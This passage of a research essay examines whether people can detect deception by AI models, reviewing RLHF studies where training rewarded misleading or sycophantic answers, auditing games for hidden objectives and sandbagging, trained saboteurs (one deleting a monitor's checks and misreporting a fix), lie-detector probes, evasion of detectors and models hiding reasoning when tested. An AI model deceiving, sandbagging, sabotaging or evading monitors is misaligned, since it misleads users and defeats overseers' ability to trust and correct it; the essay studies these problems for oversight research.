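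| Raters who prefer the false answer | Reward gap | False answers after light training (β = 1) | False answers after heavy training (β = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.20 | 10% | Under 0.1% |
| 20% | −1.39 | 20% | Under 0.1% |
| 45% | −0.20 | 45% | 12% |
| 55% | +0.20 | 55% | 88% |
| 80% | +1.39 | 80% | Over 99.9% |

Under heavy training, the share of false answers barely changes when the proportion of raters who are fooled rises from 10% to 20%, but it jumps from 12% to 88% when that proportion rises from 45% to 55%. A small loss of skill therefore does the most harm where raters are nearly evenly split.

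However, a loss of skill alone can't push q above 50%, because raters who notice nothing wrong and like both answers equally would choose at random. The false answer must also be more appealing. Suppose that raters who miss the falsehood choose the false answer 90% of the time. If half of all raters notice the falsehood, q is 45%, and if only 40% notice, it is 54%. But q could also rise from 45% to 54% with no change in skill, if 40% had noticed all along and the false answer became convincing enough to win over 90% of the others instead of 75%. A developer who saw only the ratings could not tell whether raters had become less skilled or the false answer had become more convincing.

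The example is simplified. A real reward model learns from limited data about many questions at once, so it may not reproduce raters' preferences exactly. Developers also use other training signals and can stop training before a habit becomes extreme. The result depends, too, on how often the model gave the false answer before training. If it did so only 1% of the time, heavy training with q at 55% would raise that to about 7%, rather than 88%.

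A false answer that raters clearly reject also affects training more than one they narrowly prefer. Shapira and colleagues show that, when the formula fits raters' preferences, the average reward gap between false and honest answers determines the direction of light training, however many comparisons the false answers win. Suppose raters compare ten pairs of answers to one question. In eight pairs, 55% prefer the false answer, but in the other two only 10% do. The false answers' rewards are on average 0.28 lower, so light training favours honesty even though the false answers won most comparisons.

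### What happened when researchers trained models this way

Wen and colleagues' 2024 experiment, described earlier, is the best-known test of this process on real people. Thirty-five people judged answers to reading questions, and ten students with Python experience judged programs. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers.

| Task | What training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
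|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted verdicts of people judging similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Carelessness doesn't explain the rise. Wen and colleagues paid the reading evaluators $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. These evaluators used their full three minutes before and after RLHF. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and ran slightly more tests. But those programs were harder to read, and the wrong ones could pass every test an evaluator thought of.

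Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute whether ordinary RLHF would produce such a model in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They argue that major bugs may account for much of the result. In the reading task, the software cut the passages so short that the model usually could not have worked out the right answer, and the reward model did not see the passage. When they corrected the faults in one of the three experiments, training made the answers more accurate. The original team defended withholding the passage from the reward model as realistic, arguing that hurried raters can't check a long text either.

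The critics did not repeat the human evaluation, so it is still reasonable to believe that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. But the experiment is now poor evidence of how often normal training produces a misleading model. It illustrates the narrower point that a reward model without access to the facts can reward only what sounds right.

*Machine Bullshit* found a larger effect in a simulated shop. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of statements made without regard for their truth. An AI assistant had information about three products, while the buyer could see only their prices. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model from 2024, claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the buyer wanted.

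| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The training had rewarded buyers' immediate satisfaction. The researchers estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, and concluded that it had mostly stopped reporting the facts, though it was not much more confused about them than before. Palters, which are true but misleading statements, also became more common, and the estimated harm each one did to buyers' choices nearly doubled. This was a small model whose training rewarded satisfaction above all, and a developer who penalised false claims about products would presumably get a different result.

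More recent work suggests that the problem persists in a milder form. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as a wrong guess at the answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the replies that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made agreement with the mistake more common on those questions and less common on the others.

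Raters can encourage sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they already believe, without being deceived. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may see the error but find the agreeable reply kinder, or may share the user's misconception. They conjecture that shared misconceptions are a worse problem when users rate their own chats. Getting better at detecting deception would not change a rater's preference for the kinder reply, and would do little to correct a misconception the rater shares.

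None of these experiments tested the training of a leading model from late 2026, so the size of the effect in current systems is unknown.

### Is the rater short of skill, or of time and knowledge?

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading task had three minutes for a passage that takes about fifteen minutes to read, whereas the people who supplied the correct answers had no time limit. The evaluators therefore seem to have lacked time, while the buyers in *Machine Bullshit* lacked information because they could see only the price. On this view, premise 4 is wrong about what raters lack.

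I think this objection is mostly right, but it doesn't explain why false acceptances rose. The evaluators had the same time and knowledge before and after RLHF, but the wrong answers became more convincing. A rater who was good at spotting misleading arguments might have used the three minutes better, for example by checking a suspicious quotation first. But checking would not always have helped, because the model sometimes supported a wrong answer with genuine but selectively chosen quotations, which caused trouble for evaluators who checked the passage.

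Wen and colleagues did not compare more and less capable evaluators. A useful follow-up would give some raters 15 minutes and others a short course in spotting misleading arguments, then compare how many wrong answers each group accepted.

### What the work is like

Raters' working conditions make it harder for them to check answers carefully. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation standards among the problems of American data workers. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors, nearly all of whom helped train language models, and describes a system that cuts wages to the bare minimum. All three organisations campaign on such issues, and the workers who speak to them may be unhappier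 than most.

The way companies pay raters may matter as much as the amount. SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, reported in 2026 that online platforms pay workers per task, and only if the client approves the work. A rater who suspects that a fluent answer is misleading, but can't prove it quickly, therefore has a reason to give the verdict they think the client expects. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had a better incentive because they earned twice as much for being right.

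凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about people who train AI, follows a writer it calls Katya, who had lost her marketing work to ChatGPT. The company Mercor cancelled her first project within days, then invited her to another. Her induction began 45 minutes after she signed the contract, on a Sunday evening, and she worked until she had to sleep. She assessed real conversations with a chatbot, and her criteria included how well it followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. A rater can apply both criteria without considering whether the chatbot was honest.

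Tired raters would do limited harm if their errors were random, because random choices push q towards 50% but not past it, and a larger sample gives a more precise estimate. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that errors would not cancel if the same stressful conditions pushed many raters in the same direction, for instance towards warmer or more reassuring answers. They offer no data for this hypothesis, and acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content, with much less from people who rank ordinary answers.

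### Raters who ask an AI

Some raters let a model make their judgements for them. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a report by the news site 404 Media that people hired to train OpenAI's models "cheated with AI". The report doesn't show how common this is. An early attempt to measure the practice among crowdworkers examined only 46 summaries, and a classifier gave 21 of them at least a 50% chance of being ChatGPT's work. Writing a summary is more tedious than choosing between two answers, so the figure may not apply to raters.

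The evidence is better on what happens when people see a model's suggestion before they judge. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowdworkers produced more than 7,000 labels for subjective tasks, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. Those who saw suggestions often adopted them, and their labels as a whole moved towards the model's. They felt more confident but worked no faster. When the researchers used these labels to grade a model, its score on some categories rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who relied on such labels could greatly overestimate a model's performance.

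Raters who copy the same AI make the same mistakes, so in the Bradley–Terry example they bias the result rather than just adding noise. Suppose 40% of raters would choose the false answer on their own, and 30% of all raters start copying one model. If the model picks the false answer, q, the share of raters choosing it, rises to 58% (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40), and training favours the false answer. If the model picks the honest answer, q falls to 28%. Whether copying does harm depends on how often the model is right, and raters who have stopped checking won't notice when it is wrong.

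This is the most direct way in which reliance on AI could weaken the training of AI, and it requires no loss of skill.

### How much rating people still do

Automatic checks have replaced some human rating. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores the answer, for example by running code against tests or checking a mathematical proof. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, describe learning from preferences as a shrinking part of the training a model receives after its initial training on text.

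Most kinds of work have no such test. According to 凤凰网, chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much practical use, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars paying professionals to define good work in detail. On Katya's first project, several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a long list of criteria for judging answers. Each task took hours. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work through its platform every week.

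Writing criteria takes a different skill from comparing two answers. The writer has to anticipate how a bad answer might look good and include a criterion it would fail. She has more time and usually knows the subject, which partly answers the objection above. But if she overlooks something, the same gap affects the judgement of every answer scored with her list.

Models can also grade answers. Shapira and colleagues see their results as a reason to take feedback from explicit rules or other models, to avoid copying raters' biases. When participants in the *Machine Bullshit* studies labelled misleading language, their agreement was only 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AI grader matched the majority's verdict in 70–90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of people agreed. It was therefore most reliable on the examples that people found easy, rather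 than those where raters most need help.

Automatic checks can miss errors too. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the reward came from two simple tests, and the trained model wrote incorrect programs that passed simple tests. A developer can fix that by writing better tests, but nobody can easily change what raters find convincing.

People also still take part in the process. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked documents showing that people read ChatGPT users' conversations to help improve OpenAI's models. No published figures show how much of a leading model's training depends on human ratings, expert criteria, AI graders or automatic tests.

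### Labelling answers with a lie detector

A developer can direct the best raters to the answers that need them, instead of making every rater better at detecting deception. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested one such method, SOLiD ("scalable oversight via lie detectors"), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*.

1. Trusted experts label a small set of answers as truthful or deceptive.
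2. The developer uses these labels to train a detector, a simple statistical classifier that reads the model's internal activity.
3. The detector examines the remaining answers. Experts judge those it flags, and ordinary raters judge the rest.
4. The developer trains a reward model on the combined judgements, then trains the model as usual.

The researchers simulated the ratings in these experiments with the Bradley–Terry formula instead of collecting them from people, using about 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers. They assumed that an ordinary rater would prefer an unflagged lie to the truth 73% of the time (a reward gap of +1), and that an expert would prefer a flagged lie only about 12% of the time (a gap of −2). The researchers were therefore testing whether training can still produce an honest model when ordinary raters are very bad at detecting deception.

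In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, training with a lie detector produced mostly honest models when the detector caught more than about 90% of lies, or when training kept the model close to an honest starting point. Learning from answers written in advance, which gives a model less room to experiment, also favoured honesty. When these safeguards were too weak, training could instead produce a model that deceived in ways the detector missed. The method still rewards undetected lies, so it depends on such lies being rare or hard for the model to find.

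Hollinsworth and colleagues extended the tests to much larger Llama models. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies during labelling, 34% of answers from a trained model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) were deceptive and went undetected, compared with 14% for a model with 405 billion. The trend is encouraging, but 14% is still high. Marking down every flagged answer without asking an expert worked about as well.

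False alarms are the main practical obstacle. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that a detector set to catch 90% of lies wrongly flagged only 0.3% of a Llama model's honest answers when trained on examples similar to the answers it was checking, but between 3.7% and 14% when trained on other material. For one of Alibaba's Qwen models, the figure was between 43% and 67%. If 1% of 10,000 answers were deceptive, a 43% false-alarm rate would send the experts about 4,260 honest answers along with 90 lies, so the method would save little work.

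The lies in these tests were also unusually easy to verify, because each contradicted something in the conversation. Real raters often face claims that they can't check against anything in front of them. Someone also has to label the examples that train the detector. Cundy and Gleave trained theirs on 5% of their examples, about 3,250 pairs, and knew which answers were deceptive because they had built the dataset that way. A developer working with a model's own answers would need people, or some independent check, to establish whether each one was true.

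## Red-teamers and auditors who test models for dishonesty

Raters score individual answers, while red-teamers judge the model itself, as do auditors, who investigate whether it has hidden or unintended tendencies. Red-teamers and auditors choose their own questions and expect that the model may deceive them. If oversight depends on skill at detecting deception, as premise 4 claims, that should be clearest in their work, because finding deception is part of their job.

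### What testers can do that users can't

People can detect lies by reading a speaker's manner, asking good questions or checking claims against evidence. Testers' advantages help them least with reading a speaker's manner.

Judging many answers from the same model does less to make up for weak cues than it would if a tester's errors were independent. A model that sounds sincere in one answer will probably sound sincere in the next 99, just as judges believe some people whether or not they are lying. Suppose a tester's sensitivity (d′) for a single answer is 0.24, the average for judgements of human strangers. If her errors were independent, 100 answers would raise it to 2.4 (√100 × 0.24), enough to tell an honest model from a deceptive one about 88% of the time.

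Repetition helps much more with questioning. A human suspect remembers the first interview, but a tester can start a new conversation in which the model has no memory of the last one, change one detail and compare the answers. Smith and colleagues recommend such comparisons for telling strategic deception from a habit. Repetition also exposes rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations, someone who has 20 conversations has about an 18% chance of seeing it. A tester who runs 2,100 should collect about 21 examples, though she still has to find them among the other conversations.

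Testers' largest advantage is in checking evidence. Depending on their access, they may be able to search a model's training data, read records of what it did, or examine its internal activity (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, argues that access to internal activity is essential. If a model has a secret goal and always denies it, its answers may contain no evidence of the goal.

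### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a particular fault, and another group tries to find the fault without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how training rewarded it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. FAR.AI reports that the team that failed had only black-box access, meaning that it could send text to the model and read the replies but not look inside the model.

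The result suggests that access matters more than skill, but it comes from only four teams. If access made no difference and one team had to fail, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the least access.

A later experiment gives the result some support. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* described AI agents that attempted the same challenge. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and it often failed because it fixed on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Success depended heavily on tools for reading the model's internal activity and searching its training data. Anthropic had used this challenge to develop the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

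*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether human auditors could identify models that hide their abilities during tests. A team of three or four people received five versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, two of which the researchers had trained to underperform. After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and tools for reading the models' internal activity, the team classified one of the five correctly. It caught one underperforming model, missed the other and wrongly accused all three honest ones. After another 80 person-hours, in which it could also train the models, the team classified two correctly.

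Someone guessing would get one or none of five right about 19% of the time, so the first score doesn't show that the auditors were worse than chance. But expecting deception did not help them tell guilty models from innocent ones. Like the suspicious judge in the earlier example, they were ready to accuse, and they mistook the honest models' odd habits for signs of underperformance.

Auditing worked much better on an easier task. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations, then scored and summarised them. Using this material, one researcher correctly judged within two hours whether each of the five models was a saboteur. The chance of getting all five right by guessing is one in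 32.

The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had nearly always flagged sabotage in the individual conversations, but that evidence disappeared when it combined thousands of results, because even the harmless models behaved erratically. The researcher found the other two by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself, and one of the most useful scores for this measured bizarre behaviour rather than dishonesty.

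This is good evidence that human judgement can still add something to an automated audit. It is weaker evidence of skill at detecting deception, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. One deleted the checks from a safety monitor and reported that it had fixed the program. A reader needed to understand code to see what was wrong, but didn't need to judge whether the report sounded honest.

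### Skill, access or tools?

Sheshadri and colleagues tested tools more systematically. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the behaviour.

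| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| A second model that writes varied passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |

Some tools made the agent worse. The honesty tool often led models to admit faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. Tools that read internal activity raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on others trained differently.

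Accurate evidence did not always help the agent. One model had learned to write programs that contained the answers to tests instead of solving the problem. A tool gave a strong hint by revealing internal activity related to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, summaries plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as conversations went on, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

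These failures suggest that auditing takes skill, although the evidence is indirect because the auditor was an AI. An auditor has to form a hypothesis, design a test for it and know when a tool's output is noise, which is more like scientific research or debugging than judging whether a stranger is lying. Taylor and colleagues' results suggest the same, because their human team had access to the model's internal activity but found the readings contradictory and hard to trust.

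The experiments seem to give conflicting results on how much looking inside a model helps. This may be because Anthropic's agents could search the training data in the Marks game, while the agent in *AuditBench* could not. Training data is a record of what the model learned, so searching it is more like checking evidence than reading a suspect's mind.

Testers can also intervene in ways that have no human equivalent. Taylor and colleagues found that training on one correct answer from a test restored the full performance of every model that had been underperforming. It sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not reliably show which models had been underperforming. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a restricted form of further training can bring out hidden behaviour even when the auditor doesn't know what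 triggers it. The paper does not compare the method with other ways of auditing.

None of these experiments compared more and less skilled people who had the same access. Taylor and colleagues had one team, Treutlein and colleagues had one auditor, and the team that failed in the Marks game also had the least access. The results therefore can't show how much a decline in human skill would weaken audits, but they show that a capable team can fail when it lacks good evidence.

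Some outside testers now have much better access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Such access should let evaluators check a company's account of its model against internal records, which skilled questioning can't replace.

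### How a lie detector for models works

Researchers have also tried to automate the judgement with lie detectors, such as the one in SOLiD. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to build such detectors.

1. Researchers tell a model to pretend to be an honest person, then feed it a simple statement as if it were the model's own reply, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
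2. They repeat this with the same statement, but tell the model to pretend to be a deceptive person.
3. They record the model's internal activity as it processes the reply, leaving out the last few words so that the detector can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.
4. They fit a formula that weights these numbers to predict which instruction the model had received.
5. They apply the formula to new answers and treat a high score as a sign of deception.

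Researchers call such a formula a linear probe. They often measure its performance by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen deceptive answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. RogueAI players, who had to pick the deceptive chatbot from a pair, scored the equivalent of about 0.57.

Natarajan and colleagues tested probes on ten collections of honest and deceptive answers by Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model from 2024.

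| Probe | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions, as above | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each collection, chosen after seeing the results | 0.797 |

Probes trained on examples from the collection they were tested on scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten collections. The difficulty is therefore in recognising unfamiliar kinds of deception. On one collection, in which the model was pressured to contradict facts it had learned, the standard probe scored only 0.374 because it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

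The 0.797 figure is too optimistic as a guide to practice. When there are many probes to choose from, the best one on any given collection does well partly by luck, and a tester doesn't know in advance what kind of deception to expect. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kinds worry them most and choose probes to match, which leaves an important judgement to people.

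Probes can also learn to respond to something other than truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on three models, the newest of which was Gemma 4 31B. In one test, the model was told to put its answer to a sum in square brackets. The researchers compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets, to see whether a probe was responding to truth or to obedience. Every earlier probe failed at least one of three such tests. People make a similar mistake when they take nervousness for guilt. A new probe passed all three tests, but the researchers had designed it with these failures in mind.

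Reading what a model wrote can be a surprisingly good way to detect its lies. In July 2026, the research group EleutherAI took part in a lie-detection competition involving Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super. Its main method gave transcripts to a small judge model, Qwen 3.5 9B, which first answered the question without seeing the suspect's reply, then listed the reply's claims and assessed them. This method scored an average AUC of 0.926, and adding information from inside the suspect model raised the score only to 0.945. EleutherAI also tested five linear probes, and each tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

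EleutherAI itself questions how far this counts as lie detection, because the judge mostly caught factually wrong statements. The judge would have had less evidence if an agent had left something out of a report or described its work misleadingly. It was also weaker than the models it assessed, and may not know enough to check them on harder subjects.

### Who decides that a model was lying?

Testing a lie detector requires correctly labelled examples of deception. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have enough of them, because a label depends on what the model believed and was trying to do.

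Role-play can make it hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive. In one scenario from MASK, a widely used test, the model is a secret service agent and the President asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, which contradicted the facts it had been given. But it also described itself snapping to attention with a face like a mask, as if it were writing a story. A model writing fiction does not deceive anyone by having its character lie.

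An instruction may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Alibaba's Qwen, it kept saying so under ordinary questioning, though it easily gave up its other roles when asked to stop. The researchers think the instruction had changed Gemini's belief about its identity, which would make its false answer sincere.

A model sometimes writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive, which makes the deception much easier to label. However, a detector tested only on such cases might work by recognising the stated intention, and would then miss deception when the intention is unstated.

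About 25 researchers discussed these problems at a meeting in February 2026 and agreed almost unanimously that a study of a detector must explain how the experimenters established whether the model was lying (*What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop*, 2026). Their favourite proposal for a test was a game in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret deceptive task and another team can interrogate it. This would in effect evaluate the detector together with the people who use it.

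### Turning internal activity into words

A probe gives only a score, which an auditor can't question or easily check. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool that produces a written description instead. One copy of the model describes a piece of internal activity in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so a useful description has to carry information about what the model was computing.

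Anthropic used the tool while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so. An auditor needs to know this because good behaviour during a test the model recognises is weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards. The tool's descriptions can still be wrong, since training does not directly reward faithfulness, and the researchers used other methods to confirm their findings.

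Demand for tools that translate a model's internal activity into text is growing because models reveal less of their reasoning in writing. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In the same update, Anthropic's team said that the translation tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, auditors have to treat the translations as leads to investigate.

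### How testers learn, and what automation might take away

Expert auditors are scarce. Anthropic reports that they vary in skill and that recruiting enough of them for a statistically meaningful experiment is nearly impossible. Ordinary audits, like police interviews, are also a poor way to learn to detect deception, because an auditor who clears a model may never find out what she missed.

Auditing games can provide the missing feedback, because the organisers know each model's hidden behaviour. A person can play each game only once, but Sheshadri and colleagues have released all 56 of their models. A trainee could investigate one, write down her conclusion, look up the hidden behaviour and move on to the next. Comparing her first ten attempts with her last ten would show whether practice helps, which none of the experiments above measured.

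Automation could remove some of this practice. In Treutlein and colleagues' audit, the agent held the conversations and the researcher read the most suspicious ones. A trainee who only read suspicious conversations would learn to recognise sabotage, but not how to decide what to ask. She would also see few ordinary conversations, and might not learn how erratic a harmless model can be. Because the field is so new, this failure to acquire the skill matters more than deskilling among experienced auditors.

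Auditors could not do the whole job by hand. At ten minutes each, 2,100 conversations would take 350 hours, and the number of models to audit is rising. Automation also gives auditors far more suspicious material to examine than they could produce themselves. The skill they are most at risk of no longer practising is forming hypotheses, which the agents in *AuditBench* were also weak at. Trainees could keep practising it if they had to write down their own suspicions and test a few before reading the agent's report.

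## What helps human judges: practice, debate and a second model

A trainee auditor who only reads an AI agent's report gets help with the audit but loses practice at auditing. Other aids for human judges involve a similar trade-off. Training is meant to improve the judge's own skill, while a second model that flags manipulation does part of the judging for her. Debate between two models and methods that break an answer into small checks leave the verdict to her but are meant to make it easier to reach.

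### Teaching people about AI persuasion

Useful training would teach people to reject manipulation while still accepting good advice. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested an online tutorial with 274 Americans in December 2025. People taking the tutorial played the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated sample answers and picked the response a reward model would score highest. They also saw how models use emotional appeals. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked to an agent running on GPT-4o, which asked for a donation to charity, asked for money for no particular cause, or recommended hotels.

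The tutorial lowered the agent's odds of success by 42%. If half of the control group gave in, about 37% of the trained group would. The margin of error is wide, ranging from a 4% to a 65% reduction in the odds.

The tutorial may have made people harder to persuade in general, since the success rate also fell for the charity and the hotels. Fan and colleagues point out that, among people who paid, the trained group gave more to the charity than the control group ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the agent with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). This is weak evidence of better judgement, because the tutorial may have changed who paid. The study also measured persuasion rather than deception detection. The conversations came soon after the tutorial, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

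Related research suggests that such effects fade. In psychology, "inoculation" means showing people weakened examples of manipulation so that they recognise it later. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) applies the idea to teaching about AI and cites evidence that the effects of inoculation against misinformation weaken after about 13 days without a reminder. Its own evidence is informal observations of students, who began to question AI output after seeing it fail badly, and it calls for a randomised trial with a delayed test. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) describes an evaluation in which Facebook's tips for spotting false news improved Americans' discernment by 26.5%, but the improvement did not last.

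Training can also make people doubt genuine things. The paper on intelligence analysts cites studies in which people who learned to spot AI-generated faces became worse at recognising real ones. Inoculation against misinformation seems to do better. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments in which it improved discernment without causing general distrust. But the same paper also cites five studies in which people became better at identifying emotional manipulation but didn't get better at telling true from false unless the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy.

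Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether advance briefings help people resist manipulation. They asked 150 people to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation with a GPT-4o chatbot instructed to manipulate them at ten points. For example, it praised a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative. Some participants first read definitions of five kinds of manipulation, while others read the definitions and wrote an example of their own. Neither briefing significantly reduced how often people followed the manipulative suggestions. But each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

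General warnings about AI may help even less. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which warning people about AI as a source lowered their trust in it but did not reduce the influence of its false claims on their reasoning.

### Practising against a deceptive model

None of these courses gave people prompt feedback on many attempts to deceive them, and everyday life does not either. Practice with a model could provide it, much as auditing games could for trainee auditors. An organiser would instruct the model to mislead on some questions and not on others, then tell learners after each verdict whether they were right.

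Two findings give some reason for optimism. Feedback taught students in Jones and colleagues' experiments to distrust an unreliable model, and frequent users of language models learned to recognise machine-written text.

Learners, like players of RogueAI, might pick up only the habits of a particular model. Organisers could vary the models and the instructions, but they can't include models that don't exist yet. Practice in checking claims would probably stay useful for longer than practice in recognising a style, because people can look up a source whichever model they are judging.

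Choosing the base rate of deception in practice answers is also difficult. If half of the answers are deceptive, people may learn to be far too suspicious for ordinary use. If only 1% are deceptive, a learner has to judge 1,000 answers to see ten deceptions. One compromise is to train people on an even mix and then test them on a realistic one, counting both the honest answers they reject and the deceptive ones they accept.

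Someone could also use the exercise's records of which lies fooled people, and which didn't, to train a more deceptive model. Organisers could restrict access to them, but that gets harder as more people take part.

Practice can't supply the knowledge needed to check a model's answers, which I think is the most serious objection to it. It therefore seems most useful for people who already know a subject, such as doctors or programmers, and need to learn where models tend to mislead in it. A convincing trial would test them some weeks after the practice, on a different model.

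### Two models arguing

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly. If so, the judge doesn't have to find the flaw in a false answer, because the other debater will point it out.

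*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology. One was whether American policy in the 1970s had limited an existing market for supersonic flight or supported exploratory research. Each person chose between two statements, read or took part in one discussion, and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the general topic.

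| What happened between the two choices | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Two models debated | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Two models debated a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A single model argued for one answer and took questions | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Two models debated, and small groups voted | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| As above, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate on the same question and both kinds of voting produced statistically significant gains. The single adviser, which argued for the right answer in some conversations and the wrong one in others, made people more confident but no more accurate.

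These results are encouraging, but they don't show that debate makes people reliable judges. The percentages imply that 92 people judged the first kind of debate, so their final accuracy of 57.6% is within the margin of error of chance. They had started below 50%, so some of their improvement may have been recovery from an unlucky start. The nine-point gap between their final accuracy and that of people with a single adviser could also be due to chance. The safest reading is that debate led more people to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one.

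Voting raised accuracy more clearly above chance. This finding is more tentative because Carro and colleagues regrouped judges from two of their other experiments instead of running a separate one on voting. Weighting votes by confidence makes sense here because confident judges were more often right, whereas in ordinary lie detection confidence is almost unrelated to accuracy. These judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 75.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100, as it was for about 28% of verdicts. A developer could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert.

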